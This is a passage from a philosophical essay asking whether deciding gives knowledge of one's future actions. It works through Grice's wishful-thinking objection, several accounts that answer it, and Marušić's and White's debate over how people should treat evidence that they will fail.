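Levy argues that even when intentions do come with beliefs, those beliefs usually can't amount to knowledge of the future. Cognitivists often defend their view by saying that it explains practical knowledge, since an intention that includes a belief can become knowledge in good conditions. Levy objects that this explains too much. A woman walking home knows that she is going home even while a detour takes her the other way. But an intention for next month may not last until then, because she may forget it, dither or change her mind. He allows that someone heading to the cafeteria may not need to rule this out to know that she will have soup there, but someone who intends to visit a certain café when she is next in Paris probably does.

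Levy thinks it would be ad hoc for cognitivists to claim such knowledge only in the safe cases. This objection has less force against the decision account, because knowledge of the future based on evidence is also selective in this way. For example, a man may know that his wife will be home at seven tonight but not know where she will be a year from now.

A defender can treat the forgetful man in the same way. If he happens to remember the bills, he posts them intentionally, but he didn't know beforehand that he would. So his action wasn't deliberate in the account's sense, and the account doesn't cover it. But this answer makes the account's first claim true by definition, because an action then counts as deliberate only if the agent knows of it beforehand. Only the other two claims are still substantive, namely that when people do know what they will do, they know it by deciding, and that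 they don't know it from evidence about themselves.

If intention needs no belief, those claims are harder to defend, because we then need to explain where the belief comes from when there is one. Grice and Paul answer that people infer it from their decisions. Clark's example of an employee raises some difficulty for Grice. The employee longs to tell off his boss, knows that he can't restrain himself forever, and concludes that one day he will do it. He has inferred what he will do from what he wants, but he hasn't decided anything. So a belief inferred from one's own motives isn't enough for an intention, though people who have decided may still learn what they will do by inference.

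The defender's best alternative is that deciding normally settles both what to do and what one will do, unless the agent has some reason for doubt. The woman with the early train has no such reason, so once she decides to catch it, she believes that she will. The man with the bills has a reason for doubt, which stops him from forming the belief. On this view, evidence about oneself can prevent the belief, but the belief need not be based on such evidence when nothing prevents it. This is compatible with Bratman's examples and the account's third claim, but it does not explain what entitles the woman to her belief.

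A more radical defender could deny that knowledge requires belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a view, possibly Anscombe's own, on which intention and belief correspond to radically different kinds of knowledge. The student would then know that she was going to fail just by intending to, and the dispute over cognitivism wouldn't matter. But the man with the bills also intends to post them and doesn't know that he will, so this defender would still have to explain what the man's intention lacks.

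## What could make that belief knowledge without prior evidence?

At four o'clock, Ruth hasn't decided whether to catch the six o'clock train home or stay in town for a colleague's leaving drinks. Someone who knew her well would put the chance of her catching the train at 0.5. At five past four she decides to catch it, and the chance rises to 0.95. The remaining 0.05 allows for late phone calls, blocked roads and changes of heart. She now believes that she will be on the train, and she turns out to be right. If she already knew this at five past four, something must have entitled her to believe it, even though she had spent those five minutes thinking only about supper and how tired she was.

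Some arithmetic helps to show what changed. Suppose that at four o'clock Ruth is equally likely to decide either way, and that if she decides on the drinks, there is still a 0.05 chance that she will end up on the train. Her overall chance of catching it is then

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

So at four o'clock, her chance of catching the train *if* she decided to was already 0.95, and her decision made the "if" clause true. Philosophers who think she knows she will catch the train disagree about the role of this figure in her knowledge. It may be a ground, which is something she bases her belief on, or it may be only a condition for her knowledge. Good light, for example, is a condition for seeing that a bus is coming, but we don't infer from the light that a bus is coming.

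### Grice's objection

Grice raised the problem in "Intention and Uncertainty", a 1971 lecture published in the Proceedings of the British Academy (1973). He argued that if deciding involves forming a belief about what one will do without sufficient evidence, then decision is "a case of licensed wishful thinking".

Russell sets out the reasoning in *Acting as a Reason*. Before Ruth decides to catch the train, her evidence doesn't show that she will. She can still rationally decide to catch it because she would rather go home. But it is normally irrational to believe something on insufficient evidence because one wants it to be true. If deciding to catch the train includes coming to believe that she will, Ruth does something rational and something irrational in a single step.

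The argument is aimed at the view that an intention is or includes a belief, but it also threatens the weaker view that deciding normally settles what one will do. On that view too, Ruth acquires a belief for which she lacked sufficient evidence a moment earlier.

Grice can't forbid all beliefs that lack prior evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people often know what they believe without having observed or inferred it. Ruth can say whether she thinks the drinks will be dull without studying her own behaviour. We still need to explain how she could know in a similar way about something that will happen at a railway station in two hours.

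### Inferring the action from the intention

Paul has developed in detail Grice's own solution, that people infer what they will do from the condition of their will. Piñeros Glasscock (2020), in *Alienation or Regress*, sets out the inference she has in mind, which in Ruth's case would be:

1. I intend to catch the six o'clock train.
2. If I intend to catch it, then in circumstances like these I will.
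3. So I will catch it.

The 0.95 measures the support for premise 2. Ruth's evidence for that premise would include her ability to get to the station, the state of the roads, and her record of doing what she intends. She had all of this at four o'clock, but she lacked premise 1, which became true when she decided. The figure is therefore part of the ground of her knowledge, and she can use it as soon as she knows what she intends.

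Paul holds that people know their intentions through their decisions. Ruth is aware of having just decided to catch the train, and deciding normally leaves a person with an intention, so she can ascribe one to herself. It would be strange if she had to find it out by watching herself. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this "decision-based self-ascription". They also explain why Paul doesn't think people can work out their intentions from what would be worth doing. Sometimes a person intends to do what she thinks is worse, and sometimes her reasons don't favour either option. If Ruth thinks she ought to go to the drinks, asking herself what she ought to do will give her the wrong answer about what she intends.

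This view is attractive because it needs no special kind of knowledge. It also explains what the forgetful man with the bills lacks, since he has good reason to doubt premise 2. Ruth doesn't notice herself making an inference, but Paul replies that inferences can be quick, automatic and unconscious.

However, a chance of 0.95 is not obviously enough. Someone who holds one of the twenty tickets in a raffle has a 0.95 chance of losing, but most people would say she doesn't know before the draw that she will lose. So Ruth can't rely on the frequency alone. She needs more specific information, for example that the roads are clear and that she isn't easily talked into staying out. She may well have it, but any view that bases her knowledge on the figure has the same problem.

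Piñeros Glasscock objects to how Ruth would have to believe premise 2. Ruth has to act to catch the train, whereas a burning fire will warm a room unless somebody interferes. If she accepts premise 2 as a generalisation about herself, like "If the fire is burning, the room will warm up", she treats her action as something that will simply happen, given her intention. Piñeros Glasscock calls this "alienated" knowledge and illustrates it with Moria, who writes down every plan and obeys her notes as absolute commands. When someone asks what she is doing that day, she reads in her notes that she will go to the gym and concludes that she will. Her knowledge comes from an intention of hers, but she knows what she will do as a spectator would.

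Suppose instead that Ruth accepts premise 2 because she knows she will carry out her intention. If carrying out her intention to catch the train is the same thing as catching the train, she has assumed the conclusion. If it is a separate action, she needs another inference to know she will perform it, and then another, without end.

The argument from alienation is weaker than it looks, because Ruth can believe that her intentions are reliable without thinking that they are beyond her control. As Hieronymi points out in discussing the student with the chip, one can be confident about something and still think it depends on oneself. Ruth might think, "I could still change my mind, but I won't, because nothing at the drinks is worth missing supper for." Piñeros Glasscock would ask what entitles her to say that she won't. If she cites her record, she is treating herself as she would treat anyone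 else with that record. If she cites the supper, she is giving a practical reason and seems to be deciding again. An inferentialist can accept that she relies on her record, but then has to give up the claim that her knowledge doesn't rest on evidence about herself.

### A belief that supplies its own evidence

Gilbert Harman and Velleman deny that the evidence must come first. They hold that a person may form a belief if she knows that it will be true and that she will have sufficient evidence for it once she has formed it. At four o'clock, Ruth knows that if she settles on catching the train, she probably will catch it. When she settles on it at five past four, the fact that she now believes she will catch it raises the chance to 0.95. She gains this evidence when she forms the belief, and it supports the belief from then on.

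Inferentialists appeal to the same evidence, but they think Ruth first has an intention and then infers a belief from it, whereas Velleman thinks the intention is the belief.

This gives a direct reply to Grice. Wishful thinking is usually a bad way to form beliefs because wanting something to be true doesn't make it true. A man's belief that his lottery ticket will win doesn't improve his chance of winning, but Ruth's belief does improve her chance of catching the train, and she knows this. Russell replies that forming the belief is still a leap of faith, because she isn't justified in holding it until she has formed it. This seems too strict, since Ruth never holds a belief that her evidence fails to support.

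In *Intention as Faith*, Langton (2004) develops the comparison with faith using an example from William James. A climber in the Alps can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never made such a jump and has no evidence that he can. If hope makes him sure that he will land safely, his confidence steadies his feet and he gets across. If he doubts it, he hesitates until he is exhausted, and falls. His belief that he will land safely is wishful, because he holds it out of a desire to get across, and it is also self-fulfilling.

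Suppose that the climber's chances are the same as Ruth's, 0.5 of getting across if he is unsure of himself and 0.95 if he is confident, and that he knows this. He then meets Harman and Velleman's condition, so if Ruth may believe that she will catch the train, he may believe that he will land safely. Many people will doubt that he could form the belief for that reason, or that he should.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the doubt about whether he could. A box contains a card that is whatever colour you believe it is. You know that "It's red" and "It's green" would each be true if you believed it, but it is hard to see how you could come to believe either. Offering you ten pounds for a red card wouldn't obviously help. Ruth also knows that either belief about her evening would probably make itself true, yet she can settle the matter simply by preferring supper to drinks.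 So seeing the belief as self-fulfilling is probably not what enables her to form it.

Ruth and the climber also differ in a way the numbers don't reflect. The climber can decide to jump, but that doesn't settle whether he will land on the other side, and his only evidence that he can is what he knows about confidence. Ruth has evidence that she can catch a train, because she has caught hundreds. The chasm example therefore shows that Harman and Velleman's condition is too generous as a general rule about belief, but it doesn't show that Ruth's belief is an act of faith.

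Langton also objects to Velleman's explanation of why intentions lead to action. On his theory, a woman who intends to buy butter buys it partly because she has a background aim of knowing what she is doing. But if asked whether she put the butter in her basket in order to know what she was doing, she would say no. Langton concludes that the theory makes her mistaken about her own motives every time she acts on an intention, and that a state that involves so much error may not deserve to be called knowledge. This is an awkward result for Velleman, but Ruth could be wrong about *why* she will catch the train and still know that she will.

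A more damaging objection is that people don't seem to know their next move from evidence, even evidence that arrives with the belief. If a friend asks Ruth how she knows that she will be on the train, she won't answer, "Because I believe it, and my beliefs of this kind tend to come true." On this objection, Velleman also gets the order wrong, because Ruth already has the only ground she needs when she decides what to do and doesn't have to form the belief before she has grounds for it. A juror who makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty thereby knows what she thinks about the case, and Ruth may know in the same way what she is about to do. The comparison describes Ruth's point of view well, but it doesn't fully answer Grice. The juror thinks the defendant guilty as soon as she has made up her mind, whereas Ruth still has to leave the office on time to catch the train.

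### Reliability

Reliabilists about knowledge hold that a true belief can be knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. A small child can know that there is a dog in the garden by seeing it, although she knows nothing about how well her eyes work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Newstead, and some of Velleman's later work, for applying this idea to action. If someone's intention to do a thing reliably leads her to do it, the intention may amount to knowledge that she will.

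On this view, the 0.95 comes from the process that leads from decisions like Ruth's to actions. Her knowledge requires it, but she doesn't base her belief on it, and she may never have thought about how often she does what she decides. So it doesn't matter when the figure becomes available to her, as long as it is correct when she decides.

This explains how young children can know what they are going to do before they have any view about their own reliability. It also explains simply what is wrong with wishful thinking, which is unreliable. Beliefs that come with decisions are reliable if people mostly do what they decide to do, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

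But it is hard to say which process is relevant. Ruth's decision belongs to several groups: all her decisions, her decisions to catch trains, and her decisions to go home when there is a party on. She might carry out 90 per cent of the first group, 99 per cent of the second and 60 per cent of the third. The example uses 0.95 without settling which group is relevant. Reliabilists face this problem with perception too, but it is worse here because decisions vary so much in how hard they are to carry out.

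Reliability also doesn't distinguish Ruth from the climber. If 95 per cent of confident climbers get across, a confident climber's belief comes from a reliable process, even if he has no idea that confidence helps. A reliabilist could accept that he knows he will land safely. But on the decision account, people know what they will do because they have decided, and reliability alone doesn't give decisions any special role, since a hunch about one's own behaviour would be just as reliable if it were right as often.

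### Know-how

Setiya thinks that people normally need prior evidence for their beliefs, but that knowing how to do something can exempt them. Holmen (2011), in *Ethics and the Nature of Action*, explains that Setiya regards an intention as a "desire-like" belief, one that moves a person to act. Ruth may form such a belief about the train without prior evidence because she knows how to catch it, including when to leave, which way to walk and where the platforms are.

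On this account, the 0.95 results largely from her know-how. She already had this know-how at four o'clock, when it was equally useful whether she went on to choose the train or the drinks. It entitles her to her belief without being evidence for it. The figure is what one would expect of someone who knows how to catch a train and has decided to, but it is neither her ground for the belief nor what entitles her to it.

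Know-how distinguishes Ruth from the climber, who has never made such a leap and doesn't know how to. It also excludes some kinds of luck. We can give Ruth credit for the truth of her belief if she gets on the right train because she knows the station, but not if she wanders onto it by mistake while looking for a café.

Russell makes two objections. One is that people can sensibly intend to do what they don't yet know how to do. Someone may intend to dance the tango at her wedding before she has had a lesson, and her intention may lead her to take lessons. Setiya could perhaps reply that it is enough for her to know how to learn. If she has no idea how anyone learns to dance, she might still intend to dance the tango, but it is less clear that she knows she will.

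Russell's other objection is that know-how doesn't favour one option over another. Ruth knows how to catch the train and how to stay for the drinks, and she chooses the train because she wants to go home. That is a reasonable basis for choosing an action, but it still seems an unreasonable one for choosing a *belief*. Setiya can reply that her know-how entitles her to believe that she will do whichever she decides on. That answer is coherent, but her know-how then supports only the conditional claim that she will catch the train if she decides to. This leaves unexplained why she may believe, on the basis of wanting to go home, that she will catch it.

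Setiya's account also has difficulty with future actions, because knowing how to do something doesn't stop a person from forgetting or reversing the decision before the time comes. The man who intends to post his bills knows how to post a letter, but he is bad at remembering errands. Much of the remaining 0.05 in Ruth's case reflects similar risks, since she might lose track of time or let a colleague persuade her to stay. The account therefore works best for what a person is doing now or is just about to do.

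### Relying on one's own agency

If deciding normally settles what a person will do, something must entitle her to the resulting belief when she has no reason for doubt. Hieronymi thinks that we have "a default entitlement to rely on our own agency" and so don't need evidence that we are reliable. Until something shows that we are wrong, we may move directly from practical reasons to a decision, and a decision is already a view of the future in which we act.

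Hieronymi borrows the notion of a default entitlement from the philosopher Tyler Burge. For comparison, someone adding up a long column of figures relies on her memory of the running total. She doesn't first establish that her memory is accurate, and she would make no progress if she had to. But if she learns that she has been carrying figures wrongly all morning, she should stop relying on her memory.

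Ruth can move in the same way from "I'm tired and there's supper at home" to "I'll catch the six o'clock." The 0.95 is not one of her grounds. She could check it at any time, but she doesn't have to, and the result would matter mainly if it were bad. If she learned that she had caught only three of the last ten trains she had decided to catch, she would no longer be entitled to treat her decision as settling where she will be at six.

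Hieronymi makes this suggestion in a footnote and doesn't develop it. The main difficulty is to explain why anyone should have such an entitlement, since we have no default entitlement to believe that our lottery tickets will win. One possible answer is that nobody can avoid relying on her own agency. To check how often she does what she decides, Ruth would have to decide to look through her old tickets and take it for granted that she would carry on after the first few. Nobody has to rely on lottery tickets in that way. Having to rely on her decisions makes it reasonable for Ruth to trust them, although it doesn't show that they are trustworthy.

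Burge's work on self-knowledge may also offer support. He argues that what a person is thinking can depend partly on the world outside her, but that she can know what she is thinking without investigating that world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why the same shouldn't be true of intentional action. The comparison calls for caution, however, because Ruth misses the train five out of every hundred times she decides to catch it, whereas when she thinks "I am thinking about water", what her thought is about always matches what she takes it to be about, since her surroundings determine both.

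Being entitled to believe something isn't enough to know it. Suppose Ruth's decisions rarely lead to action, but she can't know this because an assistant has been hiding her failures from her. She might still be entitled to believe that she will catch the train. But if she does catch it this time, she was right by luck and didn't know that she would. So Hieronymi's answer probably has to include reliability too. The entitlement explains why Ruth isn't guilty of wishful thinking, and her reliability explains why she isn't right merely by luck. In that case the 0.95 is a condition for her knowledge, though she still doesn't base her belief on it.

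### Knowledge without belief

These answers all assume that if Ruth knows she will catch the train, she believes it. In *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, Campbell reads Anscombe as denying this. On her reading, practical knowledge involves intention in the way that ordinary knowledge involves belief. If Ruth's knowledge isn't a belief, Grice can't object that it is wishful thinking, a belief she formed because she wants it to be true.

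To make sense of this, Campbell needs an account of knowledge that doesn't define it as a kind of belief. She adopts John Hyman's view that to know a fact is to be able to use it as a reason. Someone who knows that pangolins are endangered can give money to a wildlife charity because they are endangered. In Hyman's example, taken from Jonathan Dancy, a man watches John McEnroe win the Wimbledon final on television and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. He is right, but the cameras have failed and the broadcast is a recording of last year's final. If he infers that his brother has won a bet on McEnroe, his reason is only that he *believes* McEnroe is the champion. The fact that McEnroe is the champion can't be his reason, because he doesn't know it.

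Campbell adds that different states can give people this ability. A belief normally provides it, but an intention may provide it when the fact is about what one is intentionally doing. She points to what people say when they turn out not to have known. She imagines meeting her housemate on the way to a bar, starting to chat and absent-mindedly walking home with her. When a friend rings from the bar to ask where she is, she can't sensibly say that she had believed she was going there and that all the evidence pointed to it. She will say that she meant to go and forgot. When she fails to know, she is left with an intention, whereas someone who is wrong about pangolins is left with a mistaken belief.

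This also explains why practical knowledge needs no evidence. Evidence helps us make a judgement match the facts, but Ruth, like Anscombe's shopper with his list, has to make her actions match her intention. She will look at the clock to get to the station on time, not to find out whether she is going.

Campbell sets knowledge of future action aside to keep her discussion simple, but we can extend her view to Ruth. At five past four, Ruth texts a neighbour to put the oven on at half past six, and her reason is that she will be on the six o'clock train. Her intention allows her to use that fact as a reason. The 0.95 measures how often her performance matches such an intention. Her knowledge isn't based on this figure, and she never needs access to it. The account leaves open how high the figure must be, although she can't know that she will catch the train unless she does catch it.

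The extension still doesn't explain what the forgetful man's intention lacks. Even if he will remember his bills, he can't use the fact that he will post them as a reason to tell his wife not to worry. Campbell wants to leave room for the view that nobody can say when a state provides this ability without already using the idea of knowledge, so the man isn't a counterexample. But we need one of the earlier answers to explain how he differs from Ruth, whether the trouble is his doubts or his unreliable intentions.

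Newstead objects that knowing something requires making a judgement that is answerable to the facts. Campbell replies that this is true of beliefs but not of intentions, because when someone fails to do what she intended, the mistake is in what she did. This reply is more convincing for what Ruth is doing now than for what she will do at six. Her neighbour needs to know whether Ruth will be home for dinner, and if she isn't, the food will burn whether Ruth's mistake was in what she believed or in what she did.

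### Which answers make deciding a kind of predicting?

One way to sort these answers is by whether the neighbour could know about the train in the same way as Ruth. On Grice's and Paul's view she could, because once Ruth has told her of the decision, the neighbour can reason from premises 1 and 2 to the same conclusion. Ruth has a special way of knowing premise 1, because she made the decision. Deciding and predicting are still different acts on this view, but Ruth knows what she will do by predicting it from her intention.

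Harman and Velleman take an intermediate view. When Ruth forms the belief that she will catch the train, she isn't predicting it, because the evidence for it isn't there yet. Once she has formed the belief, she holds it on evidence that includes her own state of mind, and the neighbour could use that evidence too. This view conflicts with the claim that practical knowledge doesn't rest on evidence about the agent.

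Reliabilists can accept that claim, but reliabilism gives them no reason to treat a decision differently from a dependable hunch. Setiya, Hieronymi and Campbell all distinguish deciding from predicting. On their accounts, the neighbour can't reach the conclusion the way Ruth does, because she can't rely on Ruth's know-how or agency as her own, or intend to catch the train on Ruth's behalf.

Of these three accounts, Hieronymi's best fits the two-hour wait for the train, provided it includes reliability as a condition. Know-how does too little to protect a decision from second thoughts, and Campbell's account still leaves open which intentions are knowledge. If reliability is a condition, Ruth can know at five past four that she will catch the train because she has decided to, while her neighbour knows it from Ruth's message and good record. Ruth also depends on that record, but in a weaker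 sense, because she would lose her entitlement if she learned it was bad.

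## What should you believe when the evidence says you will fail?

People make some of their most important decisions despite evidence that they may well fail to carry them out. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) asks what someone who makes such a decision should believe about her future.

One of his examples is a smoker who decides to quit. She throws away her cigarettes, tells her family she won't smoke any more, and moves her restaurant booking to the non-smoking section. She has also read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good. She has no record of her own to go on, her willpower is about average, and she has no special incentive such as a baby on the way. Her doctor, who knows all this, expects her to smoke again. The smoker has the same evidence, so it seems she should expect it too.

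But if she does, it is hard to take her decision seriously. Her family would wonder about her resolve if she said "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail", and she would have little reason to change the booking. Marušić adds that the point of a decision is to settle what you will do, and she hasn't settled that she will quit if she thinks she probably won't. Promises raise the same problem. A groom about to promise his bride that he will spend his life with her knows the divorce rate. The wedding photographer may reasonably doubt that the marriage will last, but if the groom doubts it too, his promise seems insincere.

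Marušić calls an action difficult for someone if she is fairly likely to fail at it even after seriously deciding to do it. Landing a plane isn't difficult in this sense for a pilot. An action can be difficult even if success is more likely than failure. Similarly, we shouldn't simply believe that a train will be on time if it has a 0.66 chance of being on time.

### Trying, hedging and giving up

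Deciding only to try does not solve the smoker's problem, though it is many people's first thought. If trying means refusing a cigarette when she badly wants one, it is as difficult as quitting, and she has as much reason to doubt that she will keep it up. If trying allows her to smoke whenever she really feels like it, she has hardly decided anything. In an interview with Marshall, in *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić says that "I promise to try to be faithful to you" rings hollow for a similar reason. It makes sense to promise only to try to arrive by two o'clock, because a late train could stop you. Nothing similar can stop you from being faithful, so promising only to try suggests that you may not keep trying.

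The groom might instead be 66 per cent confident that he will stay. Marušić replies that you can't sincerely say a friend's train will be on time if you are 66 per cent confident that it will be, and that a promise surely requires at least as much confidence as a plain statement.

Some philosophers think that people can intend to do what they don't believe they will do. They may say that the smoker can intend to quit while believing that she probably won't. Marušić thinks this combination is irrational even if she keeps it to herself, because she can't act both as if she will quit and as if she probably won't. But it seems she can act in both ways, for example by throwing away her cigarettes and booking an appointment with her doctor in case she relapses.

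She could also avoid the problem by not deciding to quit. Velleman comes close to recommending this when he says that nobody is entitled to intend something without reason to believe that she will do it if she intends to. Marušić objects that this would rule out too much, such as saving for a house, learning Chinese or getting one's children to eat vegetables. It also doesn't help someone who has already decided, since she may do best to stick with her decision even if she should never have made it.

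### Difficulty as something to plan for

Marušić argues that the smoker should believe she will quit if she has good enough practical reasons to decide to. Quitting is up to her, so she should settle whether she will quit by considering whether to quit. We should therefore judge her belief by the standards that apply to her decision, not by how well it fits the statistics.

This doesn't justify optimism in general. On Marušić's definition, something is up to a person if she could fail to do it only by ceasing to try. Getting into Yale Law School isn't up to an applicant, because she can do her best and still lose to stronger candidates. Staying married doesn't seem to be up to the groom either, since his wife might leave him. Marušić answers that everyone at the wedding understands that they should set this possibility aside. But then the groom is entitled to believe only that *he* won't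 end the marriage, which is less than most couples hope for.

The smoker shouldn't ignore the statistics. Marušić and Schwenkler use another example in *Agency and Evidence* to explain what she should do with them. A woman wants to run a marathon that assigns its places by lottery. She has an 80 per cent chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80 per cent chance of running. She can't treat the two risks alike, even though a bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. She can decide to run if she gets a place, but she hasn't yet decided to run if she makes it depend on whether she still feels like it on the day. An injured ankle would give her a reason to stay at home, but wanting to sleep in would not.

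She considers the risk that she will give up when she decides whether the race is worth the effort and how to prepare for it. She might join a training group, or watch films about runners the week before so that she doesn't lose heart. But she doesn't conclude that there is a one in five chance she will drop out. If she did, Marušić and Schwenkler argue, she would have to say "I will run, though there is a 20 per cent chance that I won't", which they consider incoherent.

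So people sometimes have to refrain from drawing a conclusion that their evidence supports. Marušić accepts this and applies it to St Peter, whom Anscombe discusses at the end of *Intention*. Peter insists he won't deny knowing Christ, although Christ has just told him he will do so three times. Marušić thinks Peter is right to stand by his intention and not to believe the prophecy. He suspects some readers will think this refutes his view.

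A more everyday difficulty arises if the smoker can choose between cheap nicotine patches and a clinic that costs a month's wages. Whether the clinic is worth the money depends on how likely she is to relapse without it. She can't infer this from the fact that quitting will take a great deal of effort, because she may be willing to make the effort. To choose well, she seems to need the forecast that Marušić wants her to do without.

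### Planning around oneself

Hieronymi agrees that evidence of difficulty belongs in planning, but she thinks it may also support a forecast. A person can find her bookmaker's odds convincing even when the bet is on her own behaviour. Her practical reasons then support one future and her evidence another, and only one can happen. Hieronymi acknowledges that she may not have solved Marušić's problem, since she hasn't said what the smoker should believe if his practical reasons and his evidence can't be reconciled.

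People can often bring what they expect to happen into line with what they think best. A father thinks it best to let his baby cry for a while but knows that he will give in, so he goes out and leaves his partner in charge. He now expects the baby to be left to cry for a while, as he thinks best. Hieronymi says something is still wrong with his agency, because he has had to plan around his own future decision as if it were someone else's.

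The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. An editor invites him to review a book. The best thing would be to accept and write the review, but he knows from experience that he would put it off and never do it. Hieronymi doubts that "difficulty" is the right word for his problem. Writing the review might be easy if he could count on himself to sit down and do it, but he can't. He could place a bet that would cost him dearly if he missed the deadline. If nothing like that would work, she thinks he should decline, since it would be irresponsible to accept and just resolve more firmly to write it.

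White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, discusses a method, which he credits to Frank Jackson, that supports the same advice. Procrastinate should compare the expected values of accepting and declining, given how likely he is to follow through. Suppose that a finished review is worth 10, a refusal is worth 4 because someone else can write the review, and an unkept promise is worth nothing. If he has a 0.2 chance of finishing, the expected value of accepting is

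0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

which is less than 4, so he should decline. He should accept only if his chance of finishing is above 0.4.

White applies similar reasoning to someone who would like to phone her mother on Mother's Day. A kind phone call would be best, but the daughter has good reason to predict that she will say something cruel if she calls. White thinks the daughter should probably send an email, which is a little cold but won't hurt her mother. Marušić's later term for this kind of reasoning is "epistemic evasion". In his view, the daughter is predicting how she will speak when she should be deciding how to speak, so she treats her words as if they weren't up to her.

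White replies that she can accept full responsibility for anything she says on the phone. She denies only that she can settle *now* what she will say, because she expects that when her mother asks about her love life, she will abandon any resolution to be kind. This seems right, since an action can be up to a person when the time comes even if she can't settle it in advance.

Marušić also argues that if people could make only the decisions they expected to carry out, their practical reasons would matter only as predictors of their behaviour. White answers with the example of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green expects that if he went in, he would turn round and leave without confessing. He should still go in, because confessing matters so much that even a small chance of it is worth taking. So a person can take into account that he expects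 to fail and still give his reasons their full weight.

### Pierre's secret

If people can justify a second-best choice by predicting their own failings, they can also use such predictions as excuses. In White's example, a friend tells Pierre an embarrassing secret and trusts him to keep it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let this one out eventually, so he tells it now, when it will improve his standing with the popular crowd. His calculation of expected value may be correct, since a betrayal that brings some benefit is better than one that brings none. But he seems to be making excuses for giving in to temptation.

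Pierre's selfishness is only part of the trouble. White thinks Pierre would still be wrong if he told the secret to cheer somebody up. A dieter makes the same mistake when he eats a pizza with extra cheese on the grounds that he will soon abandon his diet anyway, though he harms only himself.

White proposes a rule, the "anti-opportunism constraint", to separate these cases from the email. When someone expects to fall short of the best course, she may choose the second best only for reasons that don't conflict with the best. The daughter writes to spare her mother's feelings, and a kind phone call would also have served that aim. Pierre tells the secret to become popular, which he could do only by betraying his friend. His duty to his friend already outweighed that aim, and expecting to be disloyal later doesn't make popularity a good reason now. Under this rule, people may use forecasts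 of their own wrongdoing to limit the damage, but not to gain something they would otherwise have to give up.

A second version of Pierre predicts that if he doesn't tell the secret now, he will blurt it out later, when it would do his friend's reputation far more harm. So he tells it now, in company where it will do little damage. White's rule allows this reason, because protecting his friend's reputation is also a reason for keeping quiet. Hieronymi agrees with White about both Pierres, but she describes the first one's fault slightly differently. She says he avoids a bad decision later by acting now on the same kind of bad reason.

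The rule doesn't exclude every suspect use of a forecast. White describes Patty, who resolves to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full packet because she will probably relapse and doesn't want to waste ten dollars. The rule permits her reason because saving money is compatible with quitting, but keeping the cigarettes makes relapse more likely. White considers a further rule for such cases but leaves the question open, since expected value may already favor throwing the packet away. A small increase in her chance of quitting could easily be worth more than ten dollars.

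### Sartre's two forms of bad faith

Philosophers often say that people who predict their own failures are in bad faith, Sartre's term for deceiving oneself about one's freedom. Hieronymi finds two forms of it in Sartre. The first is treating a forecast as if it settled the decision, like a student with the chip who waits for her decision to arrive. White imagines a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. When you urge him to save it, he says you have missed his point because he is only making a prediction, even though he will gamble the money only if he decides to.

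In the second form, someone treats a decision as if it fixed the future. Sartre's example is a gambler who has sworn off gambling and expects his resolution to hold him back without further effort from him. When he sees the tables again, he finds that he can still abandon the resolution and has to make an effort to keep it.

Neither description fits the daughter who sends the email. She doesn't pretend her forecast has made a decision for her, and she has stopped relying on a resolution she expects to break. The first Pierre isn't in bad faith in Hieronymi's sense either. He knows he is choosing to betray his friend, and his fault is that he does so for a bad reason.

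The gambler's mistake doesn't undermine the decision account, even though that account also says that someone can learn what she will do from her decision. Ruth expects to leave the office because she still wants to go home. She doesn't expect her decision to get her to the station by itself.

### What the smoker can know

Marušić denies that we can solve the smoker's problem by saying that she knows she will quit because she has decided to. Suppose that you do a long calculation correctly, and then an equally good mathematician gets a different answer. You no longer know that your answer is right, even though it is and you didn't work it out from evidence about yourself. In the same way, the relapse statistics prevent the smoker from knowing that she will quit, even if she never smokes again. Marušić adds that if she did know, her doctor could know too, just by learning of her decision.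 But given the statistics, the doctor plainly can't. The smoker can't regain the knowledge by ignoring the statistics, because she still has that evidence.

If Marušić is right, a decision can give someone a rational belief about her future that isn't knowledge. This is a serious limit on the decision account. A defender could reply, as with the man who might forget his bills, that the action isn't deliberate in the account's sense. This reply is much harder to accept for a smoker who quits after months of effort, since few things people do are more deliberate in the ordinary sense.

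Marušić and Schwenkler also give no figure for how low the risk of failure must be before someone can know what she will do. They hold that a 20 per cent risk of giving up is enough to stop the runner from knowing that she will run, but Ruth's risk of missing her train was 5 per cent.

These cases don't refute the account's third claim, that practical knowledge doesn't rest on evidence about the agent. Evidence about the smoker can deprive her of knowledge even if such knowledge doesn't normally rest on it. People can also use forecasts of failure to choose actions that they can count on themselves to perform. By deciding to send the email, the daughter can know that she will send it, but she can't know in the same way that she would be kind on the phone. Her forecast about the phone call is why she decides to write, but it isn't her evidence that she will.

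## Can you know what you will do before you have decided?

Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, imagines a hiker who stops at a fork in the path to think about which way to go. A companion asks whether he can tell yet which path he will take, and the hiker says no, because he hasn't made up his mind. Carl Ginet and Richard Taylor had argued in the 1960s that someone in his position could not truthfully say yes, because if he already knew which path he was going to choose, he would have nothing left to choose. On this view, self-prediction can never give someone knowledge of a deliberate action before the decision does.

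### Nothing left to decide

The argument has five steps:

1. To decide to take the left path is to settle that one will take it.
2. A person can settle only what he regards as unsettled.
3. If the hiker knows that he will take the left path, he regards it as settled that he will.
4. So he can't decide to take the left path while he knows that he will take it.
5. So if he is going to take it because he decides to, he can't know beforehand that he will, unless he loses the knowledge before he decides.

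Considering what a decision is for, Ginet wrote that if we believe someone already knows what he will attempt, we can't regard anything he does as deciding to attempt it. Taylor found only two ways the person could have come to know this, by inferring what he will do or by deciding it, and wrote that "in neither case can one deliberate about what he is going to do." If the hiker has decided, his deliberation is over. If he has inferred that he will go left, he has relied on facts that he takes to hold regardless of how he deliberates.

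Hunt (1997), in *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, looks for the link between believing that one will do something and being unable to decide to do it. He asks about belief rather than knowledge because someone who only thinks he knows what he will do should be just as unable to decide as someone who does know.

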